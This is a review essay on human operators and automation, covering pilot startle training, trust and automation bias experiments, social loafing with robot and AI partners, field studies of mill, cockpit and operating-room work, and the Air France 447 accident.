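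Pilots who used the routine met 60 per cent of the criteria for good decisions, such as not extending faulty flaps any further, compared with 34 per cent in the control group. But they met only 55 per cent of the criteria for immediate control of the aircraft, compared with the control group's 78 per cent. When cargo broke loose and pitched the nose up violently, some began the routine too early. Of eight pilots whose aircraft's nose had risen too far and whose recordings survived, five started calling out readings before they had brought it back down, although the researchers had told them beforehand that flying came first. The two groups were equally good at working out what had gone wrong.

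The routine did not make pilots calmer either. Those in the routine group rated their anxiety at 5.0 out of 10, compared with 3.9 in the control group, and the difference was not significant. The better decisions may therefore have come from looking over the instruments before acting, which a functional model would also recommend, but the experiment did not test the routine's four steps separately. The pilots considered calming down and observing to be the core of the routine.

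EASA's *Startle and Surprise Effect Management*, a research summary for the European Union's aviation regulator, describes a study of similar training. Pilots who learned a technique for managing startle and surprise gathered information better after unexpected events. Classroom teaching with simulator coaching worked significantly better than classroom teaching alone. Similarly, Russell's drivers still needed practice after hearing that their steering would change.

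### Trust as a feeling

Startle lasts seconds, whereas trust in automation can build over months and affects whether the operator is watching when something fails. In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) applied research on trust between people to machines. They argue that people come to trust a machine partly by analysis, such as by considering how often it has been right and how it works. A driver who knows the car's camera cannot see lane markings under snow can trust it less in winter.

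People also trust by analogy, judging a machine by its reputation or by the category it seems to belong to. In an experiment that Lee and See cite, false alarms made people slower to respond to warnings, but gossip that understated the false alarm rate counteracted the effect. People also respond emotionally when a machine meets or violates their expectations, often without conscious reasoning. Lee and See regard trust as ultimately this kind of feeling, which analysis and analogy help to shape, and they hold that feeling influences analysis more than the reverse.

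Lee and See's explanation is that attention is limited. Nobody can keep a complete model of a complicated machine in mind, so emotions help people decide what to attend to first. Lee and See draw on studies of patients with damage to part of the front of the brain, who reason and remember normally but make poor decisions. In a gambling task, healthy players began to sweat slightly when about to make risky choices, and began to avoid those choices, before they could say that they were risky. The patients kept responding to immediate prospects and did not account for long-term losses.

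None of these people was relying on a machine. The gambling results make it plausible that feelings affect reliance on automation, but testing this would require changing how operators feel about a system while keeping its reliability the same. Lee and See also warn that trust in machines differs from trust in people, partly because machines have no intentions. In one brain-imaging study they cite, a region became active when players cooperated with another person but not when they cooperated with a computer.

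Trust alone does not determine what an operator does. An operator may trust an autopilot but have no time to engage it. A general tendency to trust machines predicts behaviour even less well. In one experiment, people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire detected 53 per cent of the automation's failures, while low scorers detected 19 per cent. Lee and See suggest that people who tend to trust machines may be better at adjusting their trust to what a machine can do.

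Feelings about a machine can also depend on the senses. Lee and See quote an operator Shoshana Zuboff interviewed about a plant's change to computer control. The operator used to judge a boiler by its sound and the colour of its fire, and said of working at a distance, "I feel uncomfortable being away from these sights and smells." A designer could treat that discomfort as resistance to change, or as a sign that the new displays left out information the operator had used.

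### Disturbance or judgement?

Chen and colleagues' equation shows how easily a functional model can include emotion, by treating startle as a number that lengthens response time, much as fatigue might. The COOL routine reflects a similar view, since it has pilots calm themselves before they think. If this view is right, designers need trials with unprepared operators and more generous time limits, but no new theory of the operator. Most of the simulator evidence is compatible with it. Surprise harmed performance in the 2017 study without a significant rise in anxiety, and unpredictable practice helped in the 2018 study although ratings of startle did not fall significantly.

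Lee and See's account implies that emotion is part of how people judge what matters. If they are right, removing it would not make operators think more clearly, because the patients in the gambling task had their reasoning intact and still chose badly. An operator may check a gauge that no procedure mentions because he or she feels uneasy. The functional model could accommodate this by assigning an importance to each source of information and letting emotion set the value, but emotion would then be part of the decision, and the designer could no longer treat it only as interference.

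If emotion only interferes with an operator's work, the calmest operator should perform best. But if emotion also sets priorities, an operator can be too calm, as a complacent one perhaps is. Schwartz and colleagues found that startling sounds slightly improved performance on a hard task. This fits the second view, but extra effort explains it just as well.

The choice of model hardly matters to a designer who wants to know how long a startled pilot takes to respond, because a realistic trial will measure this. It matters more for a system meant to sense an operator's stress and adapt the automation to reduce it. The operator may be tense because they have noticed something the machine has missed.

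## Experiments on shared responsibility and accountability

Operators often share their work. A co-pilot or a machine may watch the same instruments, and a manager may later ask why somebody missed a warning. Social loafing is people's tendency to try less hard at a shared task than at one they do alone. A 1993 review by Karau and Williams found more loafing when nobody can evaluate individual contributions, when the task seems unimportant, when a partner performs well, and when partners duplicate each other's work. At least the last two conditions apply when an operator checks the output of reliable automation. It is less clear whether people treat a machine as a partner in this sense.

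### How an automated aid changes monitoring

In the 1990s, Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier studied automation bias, or over-reliance on a machine's output. They distinguished omission errors, in which the operator misses a problem because the machine did not report it, from commission errors, in which the operator follows a wrong instruction from the machine without checking it or despite better evidence.

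*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students performed a simplified flying task. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. Half of the students also had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. The researchers told these students that the aid made mistakes but that the gauges and map were always right.

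The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 events compared with about 84 for the others.

These students did not think the aid was infallible. On average they guessed that it was right 81 or 82 per cent of the time, when it was right about 94 per cent of the time. Students who said the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more errors, with correlations of 0.44 for omissions and 0.66 for commissions. However, they answered that question after the task, so those who had relied on the aid may have been describing what they had done.

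*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) contrasts accounts that treat automation bias as a mental shortcut with accounts that treat it as excessive trust. Another of Skitka's studies supports the shortcut account. Seventy students imagined an emergency in which a computer and the engine gauges indicated problems in different engines. They made 18 choices, each time knowing how reliable each source was. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), the average was 0.01, and students generally chose the more reliable source. Skitka concluded that commission errors happen mainly because people don't check the other instruments. The conclusion is reasonable, though comparing two stated percentages is much easier than remembering to look at a gauge while steering.

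### Inspecting circuit boards after a robot

People may see a robot arm as a colleague more readily than they would a message on a screen. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, used one to look for social loafing in factory inspection. They analysed data from 42 students who searched 320 images of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. Twenty-two worked alone. The other 20 received boards with red marks around the defects, apparently from an earlier inspection by a robot called Panda, though that inspection was simulated. The marks covered every defect in the first 240 images but missed five of the 24 defects in the last 80.

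Each image was blurry until the participant moved a small square over it with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of each board people uncovered and how long they took.

| Measure | Alone | After the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Area uncovered | Roughly 90% | Roughly 90% |
| Time per image, start to finish | About 19 s, falling to 11 s | About 19 s, falling to 11 s |
| Critical defects found, out of five | 4.2 | 3.3 |

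Both groups also said they had tried hard and felt responsible for the task. Cymek and colleagues suggest that people working after the robot kept up the routine of moving the mouse but paid less attention to what it uncovered. They cite similar findings from a 2012 experiment, in which people using an automated aid called up the information that would have exposed its error but missed the error and did not know what the information had been. They also cite a 2007 study in which most pilots looked at the display showing the autopilot's mode without noticing that the mode was wrong for the situation.

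The data fit the explanation that participants looked without attending better than the explanation that they looked less, but they are not conclusive. The statistical tests of area searched and time spent covered only the first three-quarters of the session, before the robot began to miss defects. Average time was also about the same in both groups in the last quarter, but an average over whole boards cannot show whether someone hurried past the five unmarked defects. Cymek and colleagues did not measure attention directly, and they suggest recording brain activity in future studies. The evidence for a difference in detection is also weaker than the reported p-value of 0.029 implies. That value seems to be one-tailed, because the test statistic (Z = −1.83) corresponds to about 0.07 in a two-tailed test.

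It is also uncertain whether the effect was social. Participants with a robot partner also saw its marks, and marks from an anonymous program might have had the same effect. By the last quarter they had seen Panda mark 72 out of 72 defects, so they had little reason to expect a miss, and people tend to overlook things they rarely find. That would be the kind of complacency the lumberjack model already predicts.

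In *Social Loafing with Robots*, Onnasch and Panayotidis had people fill gift bags with cotton balls alongside a human or robotic partner. Performance did not depend on the partner or on whether the two pooled their output, although people reported the least effort when they pooled it with the robot. *The Psychologist*, the British Psychological Society's magazine, noted that the circuit-board experiment was a single session, so participants had no time to form a working relationship with the robot.

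### Adding a second person

Skitka tested whether a second person at the controls guards against automation bias, in an experiment also published in *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka and colleagues, 2000). Of the 144 students who took part, 48 worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. In each pair, the "pilot" steered and pressed all the buttons. The "co-pilot" helped to watch the instruments while solving multiplication problems, which stood in for navigation and radio work.

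On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events (31 per cent) and obeyed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Pairs did not do significantly better than individuals on either measure. If two people each missed 31 per cent of events independently, both would miss the same event about 10 per cent of the time (0.31 × 0.31), or about 0.6 events out of six. The experiment was probably large enough to detect an improvement of that size, but it could have missed a smaller one.

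The reason the second person did not help is unknown. Co-pilots may have left the monitoring to the pilot, or the arithmetic may have kept them too busy. Some may have noticed a problem and kept quiet.

The researchers also varied what they told participants about the aid. Neither telling them that they must verify its instructions nor adding the word "Verify" to each on-screen instruction significantly reduced errors. Explaining the two kinds of error and how to avoid them did reduce commission errors, from 3.84 with ordinary training to 2.59. It had no effect on omission errors, perhaps because the operator has no instruction to check when the aid fails to give one.

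Mosier's group at NASA Ames ran a parallel simulation with professional pilots and found automation bias in two-person crews as well. After a false warning of an engine fire, some pilots remembered supporting signs of a fire that had not been there. According to Skitka's report, every pilot in this study flew in a pair, though people sometimes cite the study as a comparison of crews with single pilots. Only the student experiment had a solo group.

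How partners share a task may matter more than how many there are. In a 2022 experiment by Cymek and Manzey, two people checked the quality of chemical products one after the other. When the second checkers saw that the first made almost no mistakes, they checked less often over time and missed more defects than people who checked alone. The circuit-board inspectors, by contrast, apparently did not check less. The finding is relevant to the EU AI Act's rule that two people must separately confirm a biometric match. Two reviewers who cannot see each other's verdicts provide a real double check, but a reviewer who sees that a reliable colleague has already approved the match has less reason to look carefully.

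### Making operators answer for their decisions

If people loaf because nobody will notice, making them individually accountable should help. Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in 2000 by making students accountable for different aspects of their performance. Students accountable for their overall performance or decision accuracy showed less automation bias. This makes sense, since an operator accountable only for speed gains nothing by stopping to verify an instruction.

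*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a similar result. Fifty-two students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Those with the less reliable aid made more identification errors unless the researchers had made them accountable.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, tested pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits and found that making them accountable did not significantly change their performance. When they reanalysed the data, they found that pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports the same link between feeling accountable and checking in both students and commercial pilots.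 The link may not be causal, because a conscientious pilot may both feel accountable and check more. The accountability instruction may also have added little to what airlines and regulators already demand of pilots.

Each of these experiments varies one or two social factors while keeping the task the same, so they can show that such factors can change how people monitor. But most of the participants were students who took part in a short session for course credit. A pilot who makes a bad decision can lose their career, and a controller who reports a colleague's mistake has to work with that colleague the following week. Blame may even increase automation bias, because an operator who expects to be blamed for wrongly overriding the machine, but not for wrongly following it, has a good reason to follow it. Testing this would require a workplace with real penalties, or at least a convincing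 simulation of one.

### Responsibility when the partner is an AI system

Recent experiments have given mixed results on whether AI partners make people feel less responsible. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations, such as bad weather. Participants had seven seconds to choose an action. An AI system left them six, four, two or one of the six possible actions and greyed out the rest as unsafe. In the last situation, every action led to a crash so that everyone experienced a failure.

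People with only one available action felt less responsible for the crash, and less knowledgeable about it, than the other groups. Among people with at least two options, the number of options made no difference to how responsible they felt. Decisions were more accurate with one option, because the system had removed every wrong answer, but two options produced no better decisions than six. People could also reject every action, but those with a single option did so in only 22 of about 700 decisions. Faas and colleagues think rejecting everything was probably not a real choice, since it could not resolve the situation.

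*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) suggests the opposite. In the first of its four studies, 302 people considered a case of discrimination in processing bank loans. On a 100-point scale, they gave the human team member an average of 47.8 points of responsibility when the teammate was an AI system and 40.8 when it was another person. The effect is small (about a quarter of a standard deviation). The paper proposes that it occurs because people see the AI system as less autonomous.

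The two results are compatible if people can share blame more easily with a colleague than with a machine, but stop feeling responsible once the machine leaves them no choice. Neither result shows how carefully people will monitor. The circuit-board inspectors missed more defects when they worked after the robot, even though they felt responsible.

Evidence on effort is also mixed. In *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025), people who worked with an AI agent each submitted 50 per cent more advertisements than people who worked with another person, which does not look like loafing. They made about 60 per cent fewer direct edits to the text, but this may have been sensible delegation. Producing advertisements is a different task from catching a machine's rare mistakes. *Idle Minds*, a series of experiments on human-AI teams, found that the effect of AI on loafing varied with the circumstances.

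Automation bias shows up more consistently. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI system had low confidence and human judgement was therefore most valuable. Seeing the model's two leading answers helped people on the 46 questions the model got right, but did not meaningfully help on the 76 it got wrong. Some asymmetry is inevitable because a wrong suggestion cannot help much, but people also adopted the model's wrong answers more often than not. The asymmetry did not appear when people answered smaller parts of a question without seeing the model's answers.

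Skilled workers also take shortcuts. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research in which experienced software developers assumed that a coding agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed the tests.

### Loafing as a change in attention

A defender of the functional model can explain much of this without a separate theory of social behaviour. Suppose that an operator checks the work of a partner or machine whenever

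p × L > c

Here p is the operator's estimate of the chance that something has gone wrong, L is the loss the operator expects if nobody catches it, and c is the effort of checking. A partner with a good record lowers p, which explains why the second person to check the chemical products eased off. Accountability raises L, which explains why accountable students relied less blindly on the aid. A second task raises c, so a co-pilot with multiplication problems to solve might stop watching the gauges.

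The model does less well with the circuit boards. If the inspectors spent as much time looking but took in less, it needs another variable for how thoroughly a person processes what is in view. Researchers would have to measure that variable separately from the missed defects to avoid the circularity that Flach described.

The values of L and c also depend on the workplace. L depends on who will learn of a missed fault and on whether managers punish misses more harshly than false alarms. Staffing affects c, as it did in the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, sorts the causes of automation bias into users, technical design and organisations. A model of the user's attention can include organisational causes only as numbers that someone must get from the organisation. Mosier's experiment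 with pilots suggests that a designer can't simply set L by telling operators they are accountable.

Researchers could test whether attention is the whole explanation by varying only whether the first checker is a human colleague or an anonymous program. The automation, workload, failure and the checker's record of accuracy would stay the same. Operators would rate how likely a miss was and how serious it would be. If operators with equal ratings still monitored the colleague's work differently from the program's, the formula would be leaving out something about the operator's relationship with the checker.

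## Field studies of operators at work

Experimenters can only vary factors that somebody has already thought of. To find others, some researchers have watched people work in mills, cockpits and operating theatres. Their observations often differ from a task analysis, in which a designer breaks a job into steps and lists what the operator must perceive, know and decide at each one. Analysts usually take the steps from written procedures and experienced workers' explanations, so they can easily miss things that workers do but can't describe, or that workers only do together.

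### Pulp-mill operators who moved to screens

For *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988), Shoshana Zuboff studied workplaces that were switching to computers. The sites included three paper mills, a bank, an insurance company, a pharmaceutical company and a telecommunications company, according to The Christian Science Monitor's review, *Computer transformations in the world of workers*. Before the change, mill operators had judged the pulp directly, for instance by touch and smell. Afterwards they ran the process from a control room.

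Operators told Zuboff that they could no longer see or touch their work. One compared it to "driving down the highway with your lights out" while someone else pressed the accelerator. Another, whom Lee and See quote, missed the sights and smells of the boiler. In *What Have we Learned from the Smart Machine*, Burton-Jones collects passages in which Zuboff describes feelings of vulnerability and a "blunt mistrust of the electronic data".

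Zuboff attributes the loss to the kind of skill these operators had. They had learned it by watching, imitating and doing, and they showed it by acting on the equipment in front of them. They rarely put it into words, and managers called it the "art" of running the plant. An analyst who interviewed them for a task analysis would probably have recorded little of it.

An operator reading a number on a screen has to reason out what it refers to. One operator said that the computer made the job easier but also more complicated, since nobody could trust a figure without knowing what it meant. Operators also became unsure of their own actions. Entering a command did not feel as much like doing something as handling the equipment had, and they kept wondering whether anything had happened.

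The work also became cleaner and safer, and many operators developed what Zuboff calls intellective skills, the ability to think in abstractions, draw explicit inferences and reason through procedures. Once they could connect the figures to the plant, they began to see trends and underlying causes that no single sight or smell had shown them. Interpreting the data often took several people, so they had to explain their reasoning to one another. With practice, some of this skill became automatic too. But some operators came to rely so heavily on the computer that they failed to recognise a real problem on the floor unless it appeared on the screen.

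Under the functional model, designers can treat smell and sound as inputs they forgot, and add sensors or microphones to replace them. This is a reasonable remedy once someone has identified the missing cue, but the operators had never needed to identify it.

It is less clear that the mill operators missed a bodily skill. *Psychological and Organizational Implications of Computer-Mediated Work* (Zuboff, 1981) reports much the same complaint from office staff in earlier fieldwork. A bill collector felt unable to control work that he could not see or touch, although he had only ever handled account cards. Staff at a bank branch kept writing paper tickets after the new system made them unnecessary, because they wanted something to put their hands on. A data analyst repeated calculations by hand and took almost twice as long over a report as she should have. Touch can't have told these people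 much about a debt or a bank balance. They may have wanted a way to check the machine, or some control over their work, and the mill operators may have wanted the same things as well as the feel of the pulp.

Interviews can show that many operators felt they knew the mills less well, but not whether they ran them worse. Computers may also change other things at the same time. In *Computerization of the Control Function in a Process Industry*, Weikert, Persson and colleagues (1993) studied a Swedish pulp company that involved its operators in the change. They list the operators' mental picture of the process, the content of the work, and its physical and social surroundings among the things that computers alter.

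### How a cockpit remembers its landing speeds

Mill operators' knowledge was hard to observe because it relied on touch and smell. Much of the knowledge in a cockpit is visible, but no single person holds it.

An airliner's wings are shaped for fast flight, so before landing the crew extends slats at the front of the wings and flaps at the back to hold the aircraft up at lower speeds. Each setting has a minimum safe speed, which depends on the aircraft's weight. If the crew extends the flaps too late, the aircraft may come close to a stall, and if it extends them too early, the air puts a heavy load on them. The crew therefore has to remember a set of speeds that changes from flight to flight.

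Edwin Hutchins (1995), in *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, analysed how crews do this in the McDonnell Douglas MD-80. Hutchins, a cognitive scientist and pilot, had observed more than 100 airline flights from the cockpit. About 25 to 30 minutes before landing, while there is still time to spare, the pilot who is not flying reads the aircraft's weight from a panel. This pilot opens a booklet of printed cards at the one for that weight, puts it where both pilots can see it, and reads out the speeds. The flying pilot repeats them. Each pilot then slides four small markers, called speed bugs, around the rim of his or her own airspeed dial. For an aircraft of 122,000 pounds, the card and markers look like this:

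| Wing setting | Speed on the card (knots) | Marker on the dial |
|---|---|---|
| No slats or flaps | 227 | Yes |
| Slats only | 177 | Yes |
| Flaps at 11° | 155 | No |
| Flaps at 15° | 152 | Yes |
| Flaps at 28° | 142 | No |
| Flaps at 40° | 137 | No |
| Landing speed, flaps at 40° | 128 | Yes |

As the aircraft slows, the needle on the dial moves towards a marker and the flying pilot calls for the next flap setting. The other pilot can check the speed before moving the flap handle. Both can see how close the needle is to the marker without reading the scale. Hutchins argues that the markers replace the task of remembering and comparing numbers with one of judging whether two things are close together, and that they don't improve the pilots' memories. The booklet stores the speeds for the life of the aircraft, the markers store them for one approach, and speech carries them from one pilot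 to the other. On this account the memory belongs to the crew and its tools, a view now known as distributed cognition.

The arrangement also helps the pilots catch mistakes. The weight panel is a few inches above the usual place for the card, so either pilot can notice that the wrong card is showing. Hutchins thinks airlines split the flap change between two people so that the flying pilot could keep both hands on the controls. The split also lets a second person check every change of setting. A task analysis that recorded only "select flaps 15" would omit this check.

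Pilots use the width of an orange marker on the airspeed dial to check their speed during the final approach. The marker shows the target speed, and its base covers about ten knots of the scale. The pilot who is not flying has to speak up if the speed is more than five knots off target. This pilot can check by looking at whether the needle points at any part of the marker, without subtracting one number from another. The specifications for the Boeing 757 and 767 instrument did not fix the width of the base, the engineer who wrote them told Hutchins. On the drawings it fitted between two large ticks, so that it would be easy to find without making the scale hard to read. Another engineer could have narrowed it without knowing that crews used its width to check their speed.

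If a computer worked out the speeds and set the markers itself, someone allocating functions to one pilot at a time would conclude that it saved memory and effort. But the pilots would no longer read out and repeat the speeds, a routine that gives each of them a chance to learn the numbers and catch the other's errors. A designer could build in another check, but would first have to know what the old routine did. This supports Dekker and Woods's case against simple substitution.

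Hutchins keeps the functional model's way of thinking and its language, but applies them to the whole cockpit. He writes that the classical approach of cognitive science applies "with little modification" to a unit larger than one person. He asks how the cockpit represents information, and how crew and instruments transform it and pass it on, which are the questions a psychologist of the 1960s would have asked about a single mind. This lets the observer watch most of the processing directly instead of inferring it from reaction times, but the analysis leaves out fear and fatigue almost as completely as the four-stage model does. His later paper, *Imagining the Cognitive Life of Things*, takes an explicitly embodied view of how people interact.

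Hutchins's evidence is more useful for understanding how the cockpit works than for judging how well it works. He calls his account "somewhat stylized". He took the procedures from an airline's operations manual and drew on his own flights and on recordings of crews in simulators. He never saw a crew fail to work out and set the speeds. This is a good sign for the system, but without failures an observer cannot tell which checks prevent them.

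### Reworking a monitor before each operation

*Adapting to new technology in the operating room* (Cook and Woods, 1996) describes the trouble anaesthetic teams had when they took up the monitoring system whose "normal" screen Hollnagel and Dekker describe. Cook and Woods followed 22 heart and chest operations, most of them with a heart-lung bypass. They used process tracing, in which the researcher records what people do and say as events unfold and works out what they knew at each point.

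Cook and Woods found that the computer gave staff extra mental and physical work, which tended to come when they were already busiest. They call this pattern clumsy automation. Averaging workload over a whole operation could hide it, because the computer may reduce work while the patient is stable and add to it when blood pressure is changing fast. A workload questionnaire at the end of the operation might therefore show no problem.

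The staff coped in two ways. They changed the machine, for example by preparing the "normal" screen before each operation, which Cook and Woods call system tailoring. They also changed how they worked to suit the machine, which Cook and Woods call task tailoring. A visitor could notice a customised screen, but changes in people's habits are harder to spot. The better the staff adapted, the more successful the system would have looked to a manager.

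These observations concern the introduction of one system, and some of the trouble may have arisen because it was new. They cannot show whether patients fared worse than they had with the old monitors. The staff's solutions came from knowing both the machine and the surgery, and a designer would probably have had to go into the operating theatre to learn what they knew.

### Work-as-imagined and work-as-done

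The gap Hollnagel and Dekker describe between work-as-imagined and work-as-done appears in all three cases. Work-as-imagined includes procedures, training manuals, staffing plans and the task analysis itself. The gap can exist even when workers follow the rules, although people often take it to mean that they break them. The cockpit crews followed their procedure almost without exception, but it did more than its written steps suggested. The anaesthetic teams added steps of their own, and much of what the mill operators knew was never written down.

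Ergonomists writing in French have made a similar distinction since the 1950s. They separate *tâche*, the task that the organisation prescribes, from *activité*, what the worker does to carry it out, and also call these prescribed and real work. In their view the two always differ, because no prescription can foresee every worn machine, late delivery or absent colleague. An analyst should therefore study the activity before anyone redesigns the task. In one method, which Jacques Theureau helped to develop, the analyst films people at work and then watches the recording with them while they comment. This helps with skills that people cannot describe from memory, but the comments may depend on who is asking, as Wallace and colleagues warned about interviews. Hutchins cites Theureau, and an earlier version of the cockpit study, *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speed* (1994), appeared in the French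 journal *Sociologie du travail*.

In *Why and How to Approach User Experience in Safety-Critical Domains*, Grundgeiger, Hurtienne and Happel (2020) cite research that describes hospital staff as the people who "finish the design" when a system fails to support them. They also cite a study in which nurses preferred paper records to electronic ones, even though the electronic records improved performance. Some nurses doubted the data, some were anxious about their ability to use the system, and some felt it would take them away from the patient. A designer who looked only at performance would have expected the nurses to prefer the electronic records.

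Grundgeiger and colleagues also discuss the video laryngoscope, a device with a camera that lets an anaesthetist see the vocal cords while passing a breathing tube. A review of such devices compared the view they gave, the number of attempts and the time taken, all of which describe the anaesthetist's performance. But the nurse who presses on the patient's throat to improve the view can now also see the result on the monitor, so the anaesthetist no longer has to give spoken instructions. Unlike the imagined cockpit computer, this equipment gives the second person more information instead of less. Grundgeiger and colleagues offer this as an illustration and did not measure the effect.

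Real work is not always better than prescribed work. Some of the bill collectors Zuboff met entered fictitious activity into the system to escape the pressure of an endless queue of accounts. Their managers saw high productivity figures that the monthly revenue did not match. Like the anaesthetic teams, the collectors were adapting to their conditions, but they did so to protect themselves. Observers still have to find out why people depart from a procedure before building the departure into a design.

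### What practitioners mean by oversight

Interviews and surveys can cover more workplaces than an observer can visit. For a 2025 review, Clemmensen and two colleagues examined 60 papers on human-in-the-loop industrial systems and interviewed industry experts. According to *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (Pereira, Ferreira and Paulo, 2026), the review found four recurring subjects: interfaces, the architecture of adaptive systems, the organisation around them and design methods. It also found systematic differences between how the literature conceives of trust, oversight and control and how the experts experience them.

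These differences could matter a lot in practice. A researcher might say that operators have control if the system has an override button, while a control-room worker might say so only if they could use the button without an awkward conversation with the shift manager. A system that meets the override requirement in the EU AI Act might therefore satisfy the researcher but not the worker. However, the review does not establish whose understanding is better, and industry experts are not necessarily operators. An engineer or manager who describes how oversight works on the shop floor may also be describing work-as-imagined.

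Pereira and colleagues found a clear example of imagined work in factory scheduling software, which usually treats workers as standard resources that work at a fixed pace. Researchers have built scheduling models that allow for fatigue, but these mostly rely on fixed thresholds or population averages, so the schedule goes out of date when a worker tires faster than the formula predicts.

There is less evidence about people who supervise AI systems in their jobs. The largest set of interviews with supervisors of everyday automation comes from drivers. *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems* draws on 103 interviews with users of Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Beta. It applies the principle of *meaningful human control*, which holds that people should keep oversight of automated decisions and responsibility for them, and it notes that few empirical studies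 have examined real systems despite extensive theory. But drivers choose when to switch the system on, and no employer reviews their decisions to override it, so their experience can't show what happens to oversight when an employer sets the pace and counts the interruptions.

### From a few workplaces to a general claim

A single case can show that a model of the operator leaves something out, but showing how often the omission matters takes many more cases than field researchers usually have. They also seldom have a comparison group. Zuboff visited organisations that were introducing new machines along with closer surveillance and threats to people's standing at work. Without a similar mill that kept its manual controls, nobody can say how much of the operators' distress came from losing direct contact with the pulp. Companies often convert one plant before another, so researchers could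 follow both and give their operators the same simulated faults.

The researcher's interpretation is a further difficulty. To state Zuboff's theory precisely, Burton-Jones had two coders spend six months on her book and two more people check the result, and he still presents it as one plausible reading. In his diagram of the theory, greater skill at the screen can make workers either more or less apprehensive, and the theory does not predict which will happen in a given workplace. A theory that allows both outcomes is open to the complaint that Dekker and Hollnagel make about complacency. Few researchers have tried to state Zuboff's theory precisely. Of 186 articles in leading information systems journals that cited the book, Burton-Jones's coders found that only 33 engaged with its ideas in any detail.

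Hutchins's account is easier to test because it identifies the physical things that store the speeds. In a simulator, an experimenter could either have the speeds read aloud to crews or have a computer set the markers silently, then put the wrong weight on the panel and count how many crews notice.

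## What accident investigations show

Hutchins had only successful crews to learn from, whereas accident investigators study systems that failed, often with recordings of the last minutes. Their reports are most useful for testing designers' assumptions about the operator. A single crash can show that trained people do not always respond as a design requires, but not how often they fail to.

### Air France 447

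On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The BEA, France's civil aviation safety investigator, concluded in its *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) that ice crystals had probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The speed readings became inconsistent, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. The captain was resting, and two co-pilots were at the controls.

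Airbus and Air France expected a crew in this position to steady the aircraft by hand, recognise that the speed readings were wrong, and use a procedure that gives safe pitch and thrust settings. If the aircraft still approached a stall, they expected the pilots to react within a few seconds of hearing a synthetic voice call "stall".

Instead, the pilot flying pulled the nose up sharply. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute, lost speed and left its safe range of flight in less than a minute. Both pilots said they had lost the speed readings, but neither called for the procedure. The stall warning then sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither mentioned it. The captain came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. He did not identify the stall either, and the aircraft hit the sea about three minutes later.

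Much of the BEA's explanation concerns the information the crew received. The computers had detected that the measured speeds disagreed, but did not display this to the crew. The screen instead listed the consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust, in quick succession. Another alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the long stall warning. The flight director, a pair of guidance bars on each pilot's main display, disappeared and reappeared, at times directing the pilot to raise the nose.

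The stall warning was misleading. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the software treated the readings of the wings' angle to the air as invalid and stopped the warning. When the pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning restarted. At least twice, he responded by pulling back, which silenced it.

An analyst who asked what the crew needed to know at each moment could have found all of these faults without any theory of the body or emotion. Evidence was also available, since Air France pilots had reported nine cases of unreliable speed readings on A330s and A340s between May 2008 and March 2009, and seven of the reports mentioned the stall warning. Airbus, the airline and the regulators concentrated on the probes because they believed that a procedure kept the risk under control, and they did not notice that crews were not using it.

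Other findings are harder to describe as missing information. The BEA attributes the force of the first nose-up movement to startle and emotional shock, made worse by a lack of practice. The co-pilots had never trained in flying by hand at high altitude, and their simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed was set just after take-off, with no alarms. The pilot flying had also been worried about the belt of tropical storms ahead, and the captain had left the cockpit without answering his concerns.

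Startle does not easily explain why the pilot kept the nose up. The BEA offers several possible explanations, including an earlier wish to climb above the cloud, a preoccupation with keeping the wings level, and too little mental capacity left for flying. Landman's stall experiment suggests that surprise may have mattered as much as fear.

The pilot also got little warning of the stall through the controls. On a conventional aircraft, a pilot who holds altitude while losing speed has to pull back more and more, and so can feel a stall approaching. On the A330, the computers removed the need to pull, even in the reduced control mode. The certification authorities had accepted this because the aircraft had automatic protection against stalling, but on flight 447 that protection was no longer working. The BEA thinks the missing sensation may have helped to hide the stall. The A330's sidesticks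 also make it hard for one pilot to see what the other is doing, especially at night. The second pilot could read that the aircraft was climbing, but could not easily see that his colleague was pulling back.

The two men also lacked a clear leader. The captain had implicitly left the less experienced co-pilot in charge. The other co-pilot held a management post at the airline and soon took the lead, though neither acknowledged the change. He told his colleague to descend but gave him no target, then went back to searching for the fault. Later he took the controls, and his colleague immediately took them back. The regulations required no teamwork training for two co-pilots flying without their captain. A list of each pilot's functions would not reveal this problem, though an analysis of the whole cockpit, like Hutchins's, might.

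The BEA draws a wider conclusion about the safety model, in which designers rely on the crew first to control the aircraft and then to diagnose the fault, as two lines of defence. Suppose designers expect one crew in 100 to fail at each task. If the failures are independent, one crew in 10,000 will fail at both. But if the same shock causes both failures, as many as one crew in 100 could fail at both. A functional model includes this dependence only if somebody thinks to add it, and its separate stages encourage designers to leave it out.

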